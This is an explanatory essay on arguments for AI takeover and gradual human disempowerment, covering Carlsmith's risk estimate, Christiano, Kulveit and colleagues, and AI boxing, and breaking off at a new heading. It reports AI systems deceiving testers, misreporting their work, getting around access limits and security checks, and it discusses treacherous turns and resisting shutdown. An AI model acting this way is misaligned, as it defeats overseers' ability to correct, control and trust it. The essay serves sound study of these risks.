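The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by having power over people. In the table, "strategic AI" means a system with all these properties. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six premises are true.

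| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build strategic AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build strategic AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
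| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also said that the people he talked to most about the subject were friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about it.

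Multiplying the probabilities of many premises also has a known bias: people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. Six premises at 80% each give only 26%. But leaving steps out doesn't make them more likely to be true, and someone who estimates the final probability directly may forget how many things have to go wrong.

Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own figures. A reader in 2026 may want higher figures for the first two premises, now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Raising both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives an overall probability of almost 10%. The other figures might change too, because if AI arrives early, there is less time to learn how to align it.

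### Why let it act?

People could get much of the value of AI without letting it act. They could ask it for a vaccine design and have chemists check the design and make the vaccine. They could also use many specialised systems, each good at one job and unable to plan beyond it. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, which is the main reason he gave his second premise a probability of 80% rather than something higher.

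But general systems are convenient. Carlsmith points out that people carry one phone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone. He also notes that a set of specialised systems that work well together may behave like one general planner. Specialised systems can also be dangerous. One that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely.

The first premise looks strong. AI companies have been building systems that act for longer with less supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A mathematician who had to approve each step would have lost much of the benefit of using it.

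Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to show how hard it would be to resist using a misaligned AI. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimps will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about humans and would take power if it got them more of either. Then a pandemic starts, and everyone knows the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. Later a Senate candidate uses them to beat an opponent who refused their help. Carlsmith thinks some people would go on using the chimps even if they knew the risk, and that the people who held back would fall behind.

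Competition doesn't always lead companies to abandon safety. Drug companies haven't, even though they gain a great deal by being first, possibly because regulators, courts and customers punish companies that sell dangerous drugs. Carlsmith makes this comparison and accepts that the same might happen with AI. He is less hopeful about harms that fall mostly on other people, as with carbon emissions, where whoever burns the fuel gets the benefit and everyone shares the damage.

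The risk also grows with the number of developers. Suppose that each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real developers copy one another's methods, so their chances aren't independent, and a good safety technique could protect all of them at once. But developers who skip safety work, like Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral, may improve their systems fastest.

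### The treacherous turn

The cleaning robot in the sceptic's example fails in front of its owner, but a more capable AI might not fail until later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this possibility a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and stops behaving well once it is strong enough to achieve its own goals.

Suppose a trading system aims to make as much money as possible by any means, and knows that its developers are testing it. They will retrain or scrap it if it commits fraud during the tests, and give it a real account if it trades honestly. Honest trading is therefore the best way to pursue its aim until it has enough money or control that getting caught no longer matters. Its results would look just like an honest system's, and a more capable system would be even better at working out what the developers were looking for.

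This supports the third premise by explaining how a system could be both badly misaligned and attractive to deploy. The better such a system understands people, the more useful it can make itself during the tests.

Something similar can happen without any planning. Carlsmith quotes a case in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying evolution in simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they reproduced. After each mutation, he measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria varied the test so that they couldn't easily recognise it, they evolved to speed up their reproduction only some of the time, which let some of them through. They did this without any awareness of being tested, because Ofria had been selecting for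 organisms that passed his test.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that deliberate deception will be common. The AI has to care about what happens after the tests, deployment has to offer it something it wants, and it has to fool people who are looking for deception. Like Aaronson, he expects early attempts to be clumsy enough to spot. These doubts are part of why he gave his third premise a probability of only 40%.

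But the premise can be true without deception. Tests cover only some of the situations an AI will meet, so it may behave well in those and badly in others. Its developers may also know that it sometimes misbehaves and deploy it anyway because they think they can contain the damage.

### Screening a hundred systems

In a hypothetical example, developers build 100 AI systems, 20 of which are misaligned, but they don't know which ones. Their tests reject 75% of the misaligned systems and, by mistake, 10% of the others. Of the 77 systems that pass, 5 are misaligned, so the tests reduce the misaligned share from 20% to about 6.5%.

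| | Built | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Aligned | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 77 |

The tests cut the share of misaligned systems from 20% to about 6.5%, or 5 in 77. But the developers still deploy five misaligned systems, and the test results don't distinguish those five from the other 72. This may be acceptable if one misaligned system can do only modest damage, but the tests need to be far better if one is enough for a catastrophe.

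The tests help only if they reject misaligned systems at a higher rate than aligned ones. If the misaligned systems learned to hide their aims well enough that the tests rejected only 10% of them, 18 would pass along with the 72 aligned systems. Misaligned systems would again make up 20% of those that passed, so the tests would not have helped the developers distinguish them from aligned ones.

So far the developers have thrown away the 23 systems that failed. Training an AI is expensive, so they would probably retrain those systems and test them again until they passed, then put all 100 into use. If retraining corrected the aims of all 15 misaligned systems that failed, only the five that the tests had missed would still be misaligned. If retraining taught the 15 to pass the tests without changing their aims, 20 of the 100 would be misaligned, the same share as without any testing. In either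 case the developers could truthfully report that every system had passed.

Retraining would have to correct at least 14 of the 15 to keep the misaligned share as low as it was when the developers threw the failures away. Carlsmith explains that this is difficult because punishing an AI for lying may teach it not to lie, or may only teach it not to tell lies that people can detect. The developers can find out more by keeping some tests out of training, but only if those tests are different enough from the ones the system has learned to pass.

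### Two decisions at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, one OpenAI model failed its tests, and another misbehaved in ways its tests had missed.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in The New York Times.

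GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in at least one way that customers would have noticed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that, according to Jain, the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Persistence and overstepping may be closely related, since a model that doesn't give up at an obstacle may try to get around it, even if the obstacle is a rule.

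The decision is evidence against a crude form of the argument, in which companies release anything useful enough. OpenAI held the model back despite competitive pressure. Its rival Anthropic released a new model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI was facing lawsuits and public alarm about its agents, so caution may also have been in its commercial interest. The third premise is also about systems that pass, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra resembles one of the 23 rejected systems in the example. A rejection doesn't show how many misaligned systems got through.

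Asianet Newsable, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, which is the retraining case. If a later version passes the same tests, outsiders won't be able to tell from that result whether it became more honest or only better at meeting the standard.

In a limited internal trial of the other model, the one that disproved the conjecture, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it got around limits on outside access and published its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. In another it worked around a security check while trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem.

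OpenAI suspended the trial. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

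This is stronger evidence for the third premise than GPT-6.1 Astra is against it. The model looked good enough to use, OpenAI's staff gave it access and let it work unsupervised, and it then did things they had forbidden. But this does not look like a treacherous turn. When the model worked around the security check, it said so to its user and in its written reasoning. It was pursuing its task by means its users didn't want, and the tests missed this because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods.

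It is harder to say whether the repair worked. OpenAI reports that when the model improved on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in real use, which suggests that the training did more than teach it to pass them. The replay is weaker evidence, because it showed that the monitor could catch bad behaviour in situations OpenAI already knew about, whereas the original problem was behaviour nobody had thought to test for. One of the incidents that OpenAI called minor also looks worrying. Without a good reason, the model explored other computers running under its user's account and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees.

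OpenAI seems to apply a stricter standard to models it releases to customers than to models it uses itself. Jain said that its bar is particularly high when it releases models to users. This makes sense if the main danger is that a customer loses data or money, but less sense if the danger is that an AI gains power, because an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the company's code, its computers and the next model in training.

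### Would it want more?

A misaligned AI may have only limited goals. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales compares two goals for a stock-trading system. One is to advise, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade. The other is to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. Only the second gives the system a reason to keep gathering resources for years. If training mostly produces goals of the first kind, a system could be misaligned and still have no use for large-scale power. Bales doesn't expect AI to seek power insatiably, partly because he thinks people will act to reduce the risk.

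Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. Even if his first three premises were true, he gave a 35% chance that unintended power-seeking would do less than $1 trillion of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina). The systems might have short time horizons or limited abilities, and people would probably have seen smaller failures first and would have strong reasons to prevent a large one.

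OpenAI's long-running model is a small piece of evidence for the fourth premise. It tried to get access nobody had given it because that would help it finish its task, much as Omohundro's chess robot would break into other machines. Its goals were ordinary and would end with the task. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the model aimed to keep the access it gained or use it for anything else. A company that asks an agent to increase profits over several years would be setting a goal closer to the second one in the trading example, and companies have obvious reasons to do that.

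### Could people take it back?

OpenAI took its model out of use when it misbehaved, whereas the fifth premise suggests that people might not do so. People can often easily withdraw an AI's access and authority if they notice the problem early. They have also given up or limited whole technologies. Carlsmith mentions nuclear power, which several countries cut back after accidents, and human cloning, which people avoid largely for ethical reasons. He estimated a 60% chance that people would avoid permanently losing power even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

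He calls early, correctable failures "warning shots" and thinks they should worry us a great deal. But he doubts they would be enough, partly because developers may stop the behaviour they saw without correcting the aim behind it. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they are better at predicting which attempts people will catch, and people could then mistake a period without incidents for success. Some developers may also see the warnings and carry on. Similarly, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

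Revoking an AI's access doesn't undo what it has already done with that access. After the long-running model published its results, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and the next six record-breaking entries in that public contest cited it. The method was good and its spread did no harm, but closing the submission would have helped just as little if the model had published stolen passwords. An AI that had copied itself to unknown computers would be even harder to deal with, and a capable one might resist shutdown.

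People's dependence on AI is the strongest support for the fifth premise. A hospital that relies on an AI to schedule its operations can physically switch it off at any time. But if patients would die while the staff relearned the work, the managers might tolerate some bad behaviour instead. Carlsmith considers a more extreme version, in which people share power with misaligned systems because removing them would mean giving up too much. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, since the systems would still have reasons to seek more power.

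### Powerful AI and powerless people

Even if AI systems gain and keep a great deal of power, people won't necessarily lose theirs. Bales separates power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and the patients gain it by becoming healthy. But when one party has illegitimate power over another, the second has lost something. The usual argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, since money and technology help with almost any goal. It doesn't follow, without another step, that AI will have power over people.

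Bales considers two ways to supply the missing step. First, an AI might want power over people so that it could use their labour, or stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. This argument works best if the AI's abilities fall within a middle range, which he calls a Goldilocks zone, because a weak AI couldn't control people and a very strong one would gain little from their work and have little reason to fear their anger. Second, an AI might leave people alone but take resources they need, such as land. This argument doesn't depend on the middle range, but it requires an AI whose goals are large enough to use up nearly everything.

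An AI that wanted something from people might also do better by trading with them than by using force, since war is expensive, people would retaliate, and some of them would have AI systems of their own. When Leonard Dung, another philosopher, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, a commenter replied that people and countries with different goals usually trade and compromise because they lose more by fighting. The commenter added that being very clever gives no overwhelming advantage in a world already full of very clever systems, just as a gun gives little power if everyone else has one.

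Dung wasn't very persuaded by the comparison with humans. He thought that a unified agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else's welfare would plausibly try to take control. He found the outcome hard to predict if the AI systems were divided or cared about people a little. Another participant pointed out that rational bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war and people think they have a 50% chance, each may demand a matching share, and the two demands add up to 149% of what there is to divide.

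What people would lose also depends on the meaning of "disempowerment". The commenter thought it would be acceptable if humans received less than 1% of the world's income but lived well and were free from mistreatment. Dung used the term mainly for oppression or extinction. Bales describes a case in between, in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People could still live good lives, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became.

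The danger depends on the kind of power that people grant. A coding agent with broad access may let its user do more, and neither has power over the other. Dependence is more dangerous, because a system that people can't do without could coerce them by threatening to stop working.

Bales thinks the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are true, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. One of the ten claims he lists as mattering to the case is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems with goals. That claim no longer looks speculative, at least if access to an AI company's computers and permission to work for days without supervision count as substantial power.

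## Power passed to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over

In Carlsmith's argument, somebody makes a bad decision by deploying a misaligned AI. But people could also lose power through thousands of small, sensible decisions. A firm might let software choose its suppliers because the software chooses better, and a ministry might let software draft regulations. After some years, nobody at either place could do the work without it, though nobody ever decided to put AI in charge. Power lost through dependence is the hardest to take back, and people were writing about this worry long before they had computers.

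### Early warnings about dependence

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a newspaper article called "Darwin among the Machines" under a pen name. He recalled in a preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that the article was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel describes an imaginary country that destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar convinced people that machines, with human help, were evolving far faster than animals and would end up as the masters. The scholar expected the change to be too gradual to notice. He also thought people already depended on machines so heavily that they would die out within weeks if every machine vanished. The book is a satire, so it is hard to know how much of this Butler believed.

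The mathematician Norbert Wiener took Butler's prediction seriously in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought people dismissed Butler because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers didn't put in. Draughts programs had already shown otherwise, since they could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

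Much of Wiener's argument is about speed. People who can stop a machine may not realize in time that they should, just as a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even with perfect brakes. Wiener imagined a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns about the huge stock of unsaleable bottles six months after he should have stopped making them. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner. A cleverer machine raises a further difficulty, which Wiener compared to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master.

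In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, described reading a passage about intelligent machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On the next page, he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this one passage.

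Kaczynski had considered the objection that people would never be foolish enough to give machines all the power. He agreed they wouldn't do it on purpose, and he didn't expect machines to seize power either. He thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice except to accept the machines' decisions. Machines would make better decisions than people, so people would let them make more of them. Society would also grow more complicated, until people couldn't make the decisions that kept it running. By then people couldn't switch the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

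Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots, and seems to have been at peace with the idea. But the prospect of people getting used to such changes would not reassure someone worried about dependence.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Butler, Wiener and Kaczynski explained why people might come to rely on machines, but said less about why the results would be bad if the machines did make better decisions than people. Paul Christiano gave a reason drawn from machine learning in *What failure looks like*, which he posted on LessWrong in March 2019 while working on alignment at OpenAI.

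Christiano assumed that AI would improve slowly enough that companies and governments would be using it widely by the time things went wrong. He thought the catastrophe would probably not follow the usual picture, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky feared something close to that picture, but without the malice. After a hard takeoff, an AI could seize power from inside one laboratory before anyone outside relied on it. Christiano said that the faster the takeoff, the closer his expectations came to the usual picture.

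The first half of his essay is about measurement. Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because trial and error won't do it and nobody can score the answer next week. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it will improve persuasion faster than it improves advice. Christiano expected the same gap to open in many institutions:

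| Institution | What it can measure | How it could score well and still fail people |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Profit | It manipulates customers and captures its regulators |
| Investor's advisers | Whether the investor believes the money is changing the world | They produce the belief without the change |
| Police | Complaints, and how safe people feel | They suppress complaints and hide their failures |
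| Legislature | Whether it seems to be solving problems | It tells convincing stories that stop people from seeing the problems |

Christiano thought that people would at first repair such failures, as researchers at OpenAI did with the robot that only seemed to grasp objects. If complaints to the police fell suspiciously fast, a city could survey its residents instead. But as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to find the faults and design the repairs, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable too. Eventually millions of systems pursuing simple goals would in effect work against any large reform.

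Christiano didn't expect a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably argue that the AI systems' aims were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some countries might stop giving AI more power, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" is about patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, such as those of growth-obsessed companies and corrupt bureaucrats. These patterns tend to spread through a large organisation unless something holds them back. Training an AI means searching through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well, since good scores lead to wider use. The treacherous turn rests on the same reasoning, which Christiano applied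 to a whole economy of AI systems.

He admitted that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right aims while it was still too simple for influence-seeking to help its score. If influence-seekers did appear, finding and removing them would require people, or their monitoring software, to understand the situation better than the influence-seekers did.

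These systems would make themselves so useful that people couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might then start a chain of failures in which the systems stopped doing what people wanted. Christiano also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it isn't carried out. Their response would have to go through the same automated system, so it might fail too.

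The half about measurement is easier to believe, because schools, police forces and companies already chase bad measures even without AI. Its doubtful step is the claim that people will lose the ability to correct the measures. The half about influence depends on a fact about training that nobody knew in 2019, as Christiano said himself. He was describing what would happen if alignment failed, and he didn't think failure was certain. Six months later, Bergal (2019) interviewed him in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* as someone relatively hopeful. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure is an average over good and bad outcomes, so it isn't directly comparable with the probabilities of takeover he gave in 2026.

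### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, removed Christiano's assumption that alignment fails. In their account every AI could do what its owner asked, and people could still lose control of their civilisation. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
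2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
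6. If enough of them go wrong together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The idea that institutions serve people because the institutions need them distinguishes this argument from older ones. Kulveit and colleagues think this idea is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

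In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have earned about 60% of GDP for over a century. You can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for money, and you have money because someone pays you to work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could take over nearly all mental work, including any new jobs people might have moved into. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that didn't. People might also stop training for work they expected AI to take over, even before AI could do it, which would speed up the change.

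Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and pays 60 of them to workers. If AI raises output to 1,000 units and the workers' share falls to 12%, they receive 120. They are twice as rich, but they have much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the workers' share falls to 3%, they receive 30, half what they had before. AI companies might also bid up the price of land and energy, and once people can't afford basic needs, their disempowerment is absolute.

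In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones, so rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe.

**Culture.** Some ideas and customs harm the people who adopt them. But an ideology that ruins every community that adopts it eventually runs out of believers, which has limited how bad ideologies can get. If AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could continue without healthy human believers. AI could also test variants of an idea much faster than societies learn to resist them. As an early, mostly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and other companies'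 models now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or join a coup. According to one view, rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. AI could supply the revenue, the officials and the police, and could predict a protest early enough to stop it. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to work out what to propose, how to draft it and what the existing law was.

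The argument about the state has the best evidence. Governments that live on oil or similar income rather than taxes, which political scientists call "rentier states", tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a thriving democracy. It was already democratic when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. A state with strong institutions may therefore be damaged less when it stops needing its citizens' money, at least for some decades. The argument about culture is much more speculative, since Sydney shows only that a pattern can spread through training data, not that it can escape human influence.

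### Altman on ChatGPT-7

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described much the same danger. When asked at a banking conference in July 2025 what kept him awake at night, he gave three fears: that an enemy would get superintelligence first and misuse it, that an AI would refuse to let people turn it off, and that models would "kind of accidentally take over the world" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). The third could happen without anyone meaning harm. The models would become so embedded in society, and so much cleverer than people, that people would have to rely on them without understanding what they did.

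Altman illustrated this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person working with a computer played better than either alone. Then the programs improved until the person only made the play worse. Altman said the partnership lasted two or three months, but it lasted for years, so the example is slightly more hopeful than he made it sound. He then asked what would happen if a president could do no better than follow the advice of "ChatGPT-7" without fully understanding it, or if he himself could do no better than put it in charge of OpenAI. He said this might be the right decision in any individual case, but society would still have handed much of its decision-making to a system it didn't understand.

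He thought a mild form of this had already arrived, because some young people told him they couldn't make any decision without consulting ChatGPT. He found this troubling even if its advice was better than a therapist's. That October, he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

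Altman's remarks show that he knows about the problem, but not that OpenAI has done much about it. He mentioned that the company was studying over-reliance. At the same conference, he spoke warmly of banks that had started to use OpenAI's models for critical processes, and repeated a customer's claim that a bank that didn't adopt AI might not survive. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure, which also helps OpenAI sell its models.

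He also gave an example of people resisting the drift towards dependence. He said that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he wouldn't want to trust it with his own health without a human doctor involved. Patients can insist on a human doctor because they have no competitors who get ahead while they wait. A trading firm or an army that waits for a human opinion may lose to one that doesn't, so dependence on AI is likely to grow fastest where competition is fiercest.

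### Would anyone stop it?

One might expect aligned AI systems to warn people who are about to lose power. A company's AI could point out that nobody will be able to check the company's figures once the accountants have gone. A voter's AI could explain that a new law would weaken the courts. People would then lose power only if they ignored these warnings.

A warning helps people who don't know what is happening, but it doesn't remove the pressure to compete. The company's managers may believe the warning and still lay off the accountants because a competitor has already done so. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can continue while each AI does what its owner wants. But AI could also ease the pressure to compete, by negotiating agreements between rivals and checking that they keep them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests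 and act as fast as the machines around them. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that protected people's lasting interests might well prevent gradual disempowerment, but one that only carried out instructions would probably speed it up. In Christiano's version, the warnings might never come, since systems trained to keep people satisfied would have little reason to alarm them.

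A more practical objection is that people will still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders can replace a board, and voters can tax AI profits and share them out, no matter how little people's work is worth.

Christiano replied that investors could keep owning shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they were in charge. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's historical parallel of England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and a firm hold on government but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that property doesn't preserve influence when the economy around it is growing fast. It is less alarming about the owners' welfare, because many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who still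 needed workers, and an economy run by AI might not need them.

A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it taxes AI instead and pays citizens an income, it no longer needs their taxes, and they rely on it for money. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution therefore moves the problem from the economy to the state instead of solving it. This may be too pessimistic, since pensioners in many countries depend on the state for their income and are among the voters politicians most fear to offend. But pensioners have this power because elections decide who governs, and the argument about the state gives reasons to doubt that elections will continue to do so.

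Even if the owners keep control, most people own very little. Kaczynski's passage also covered this case. He thought a small elite would control the machines and no longer need anyone else's work, so everyone else's fate would depend on how kind the elite was.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals include taxing AI's revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI may own, but they expect such limits to be stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the more people gain by getting round it, and if only one country adopts the limits, it may lose ground to the others.

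The argument is hard to test because, even if wages rise, GDP grows and elections run smoothly, a believer can say that the early stages would look like this. Kulveit and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing things to measure, such as labour's share of GDP, the complexity of new laws, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI.

### Research handed to AI in 2026

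Some of the clearest figures on delegation come from AI companies and concern the work of building the next AI. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how AI is driving research inside the company. OpenAI announced that it had reached a target it set the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

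Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people still had to help with over half of the agents' longer successful tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and several agents working on limited pieces of it. It adds that OpenAI's figures measure how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

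In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The figure is close to the kind of measure that Kulveit and colleagues asked for, though leading a piece of research falls far short of choosing the company's direction.

Both companies evaluated their own work. OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and took the measurements, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out, and Anthropic's figure is based on ratings by its own models. The results can't be compared, because OpenAI reported that its system could do a certain kind of task, while Anthropic reported a share of all its research. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% is probably more informative than either figure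 alone, if it rated the work the same way both times.

Companies can delegate research without losing control of it. People at both companies still supervise the agents and can take back a task, though they would do it more slowly themselves. They would be dependent on the agents if they could no longer keep up with competitors without them. They would face the problem Wiener described if they could no longer judge the results in time to act on them. The number of human interventions isn't enough to show whether this has happened, because a fall over the next two years could mean either that the agents had become more reliable or that people had become worse at telling when to step in.

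## The proposal to keep an AI in a box

People wouldn't have to take power back from an AI if they had never given it much. Boxing an AI means setting some or all of three limits, which are more or less independent:

- **Physical reach:** the AI runs on a computer in a locked room and controls no robots, machinery or laboratory equipment.
- **Network access:** the computer has no connection to the internet or to any other computer.
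- **Communication:** the AI may give only certain kinds of answer, such as plain text or "yes" and "no", and only to certain people.

When OpenAI first released ChatGPT, it was fairly well boxed in that it couldn't browse the web or operate any equipment. But its contact with people was hardly restricted, because it would talk at length to anyone with an account.

Boxing an AI is attractive because it seems to make alignment less urgent. If the box holds, the owners can study or even use a misaligned AI before they know how to correct its aims. People disagree about whether a box could hold an AI much cleverer than its owners, and whether an AI confined that securely would still be useful.

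The AI usually proposed for a box is an oracle. LessWrong's entry *Oracle AI* defines this as a superintelligent system designed only to answer questions, with no ability to act in the world, and credits Bostrom with the name. A pocket calculator also only answers questions, but it computes a result without regard to the result's effects. An oracle, as rationalists usually imagine it, has an aim, such as giving answers that turn out to be correct, and chooses its answers to achieve that aim. If investors asked for a forecast of a bank's share price, a calculating tool would extrapolate from the figures it has, but an oracle might choose a gloomy forecast because it would start a panic and so come true.

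The Alignment Forum's page *Oracle AI* argues that even an AI that only answers questions is an optimizer. Very few of the things it could believe are correct, so it needs some process to select the correct ones, and that process has a goal. This shows that an oracle has to search for the truth, but not that it would care what people do with its answers. The danger in the banking example comes from the oracle caring about what people do.

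### Vinge's prisoner

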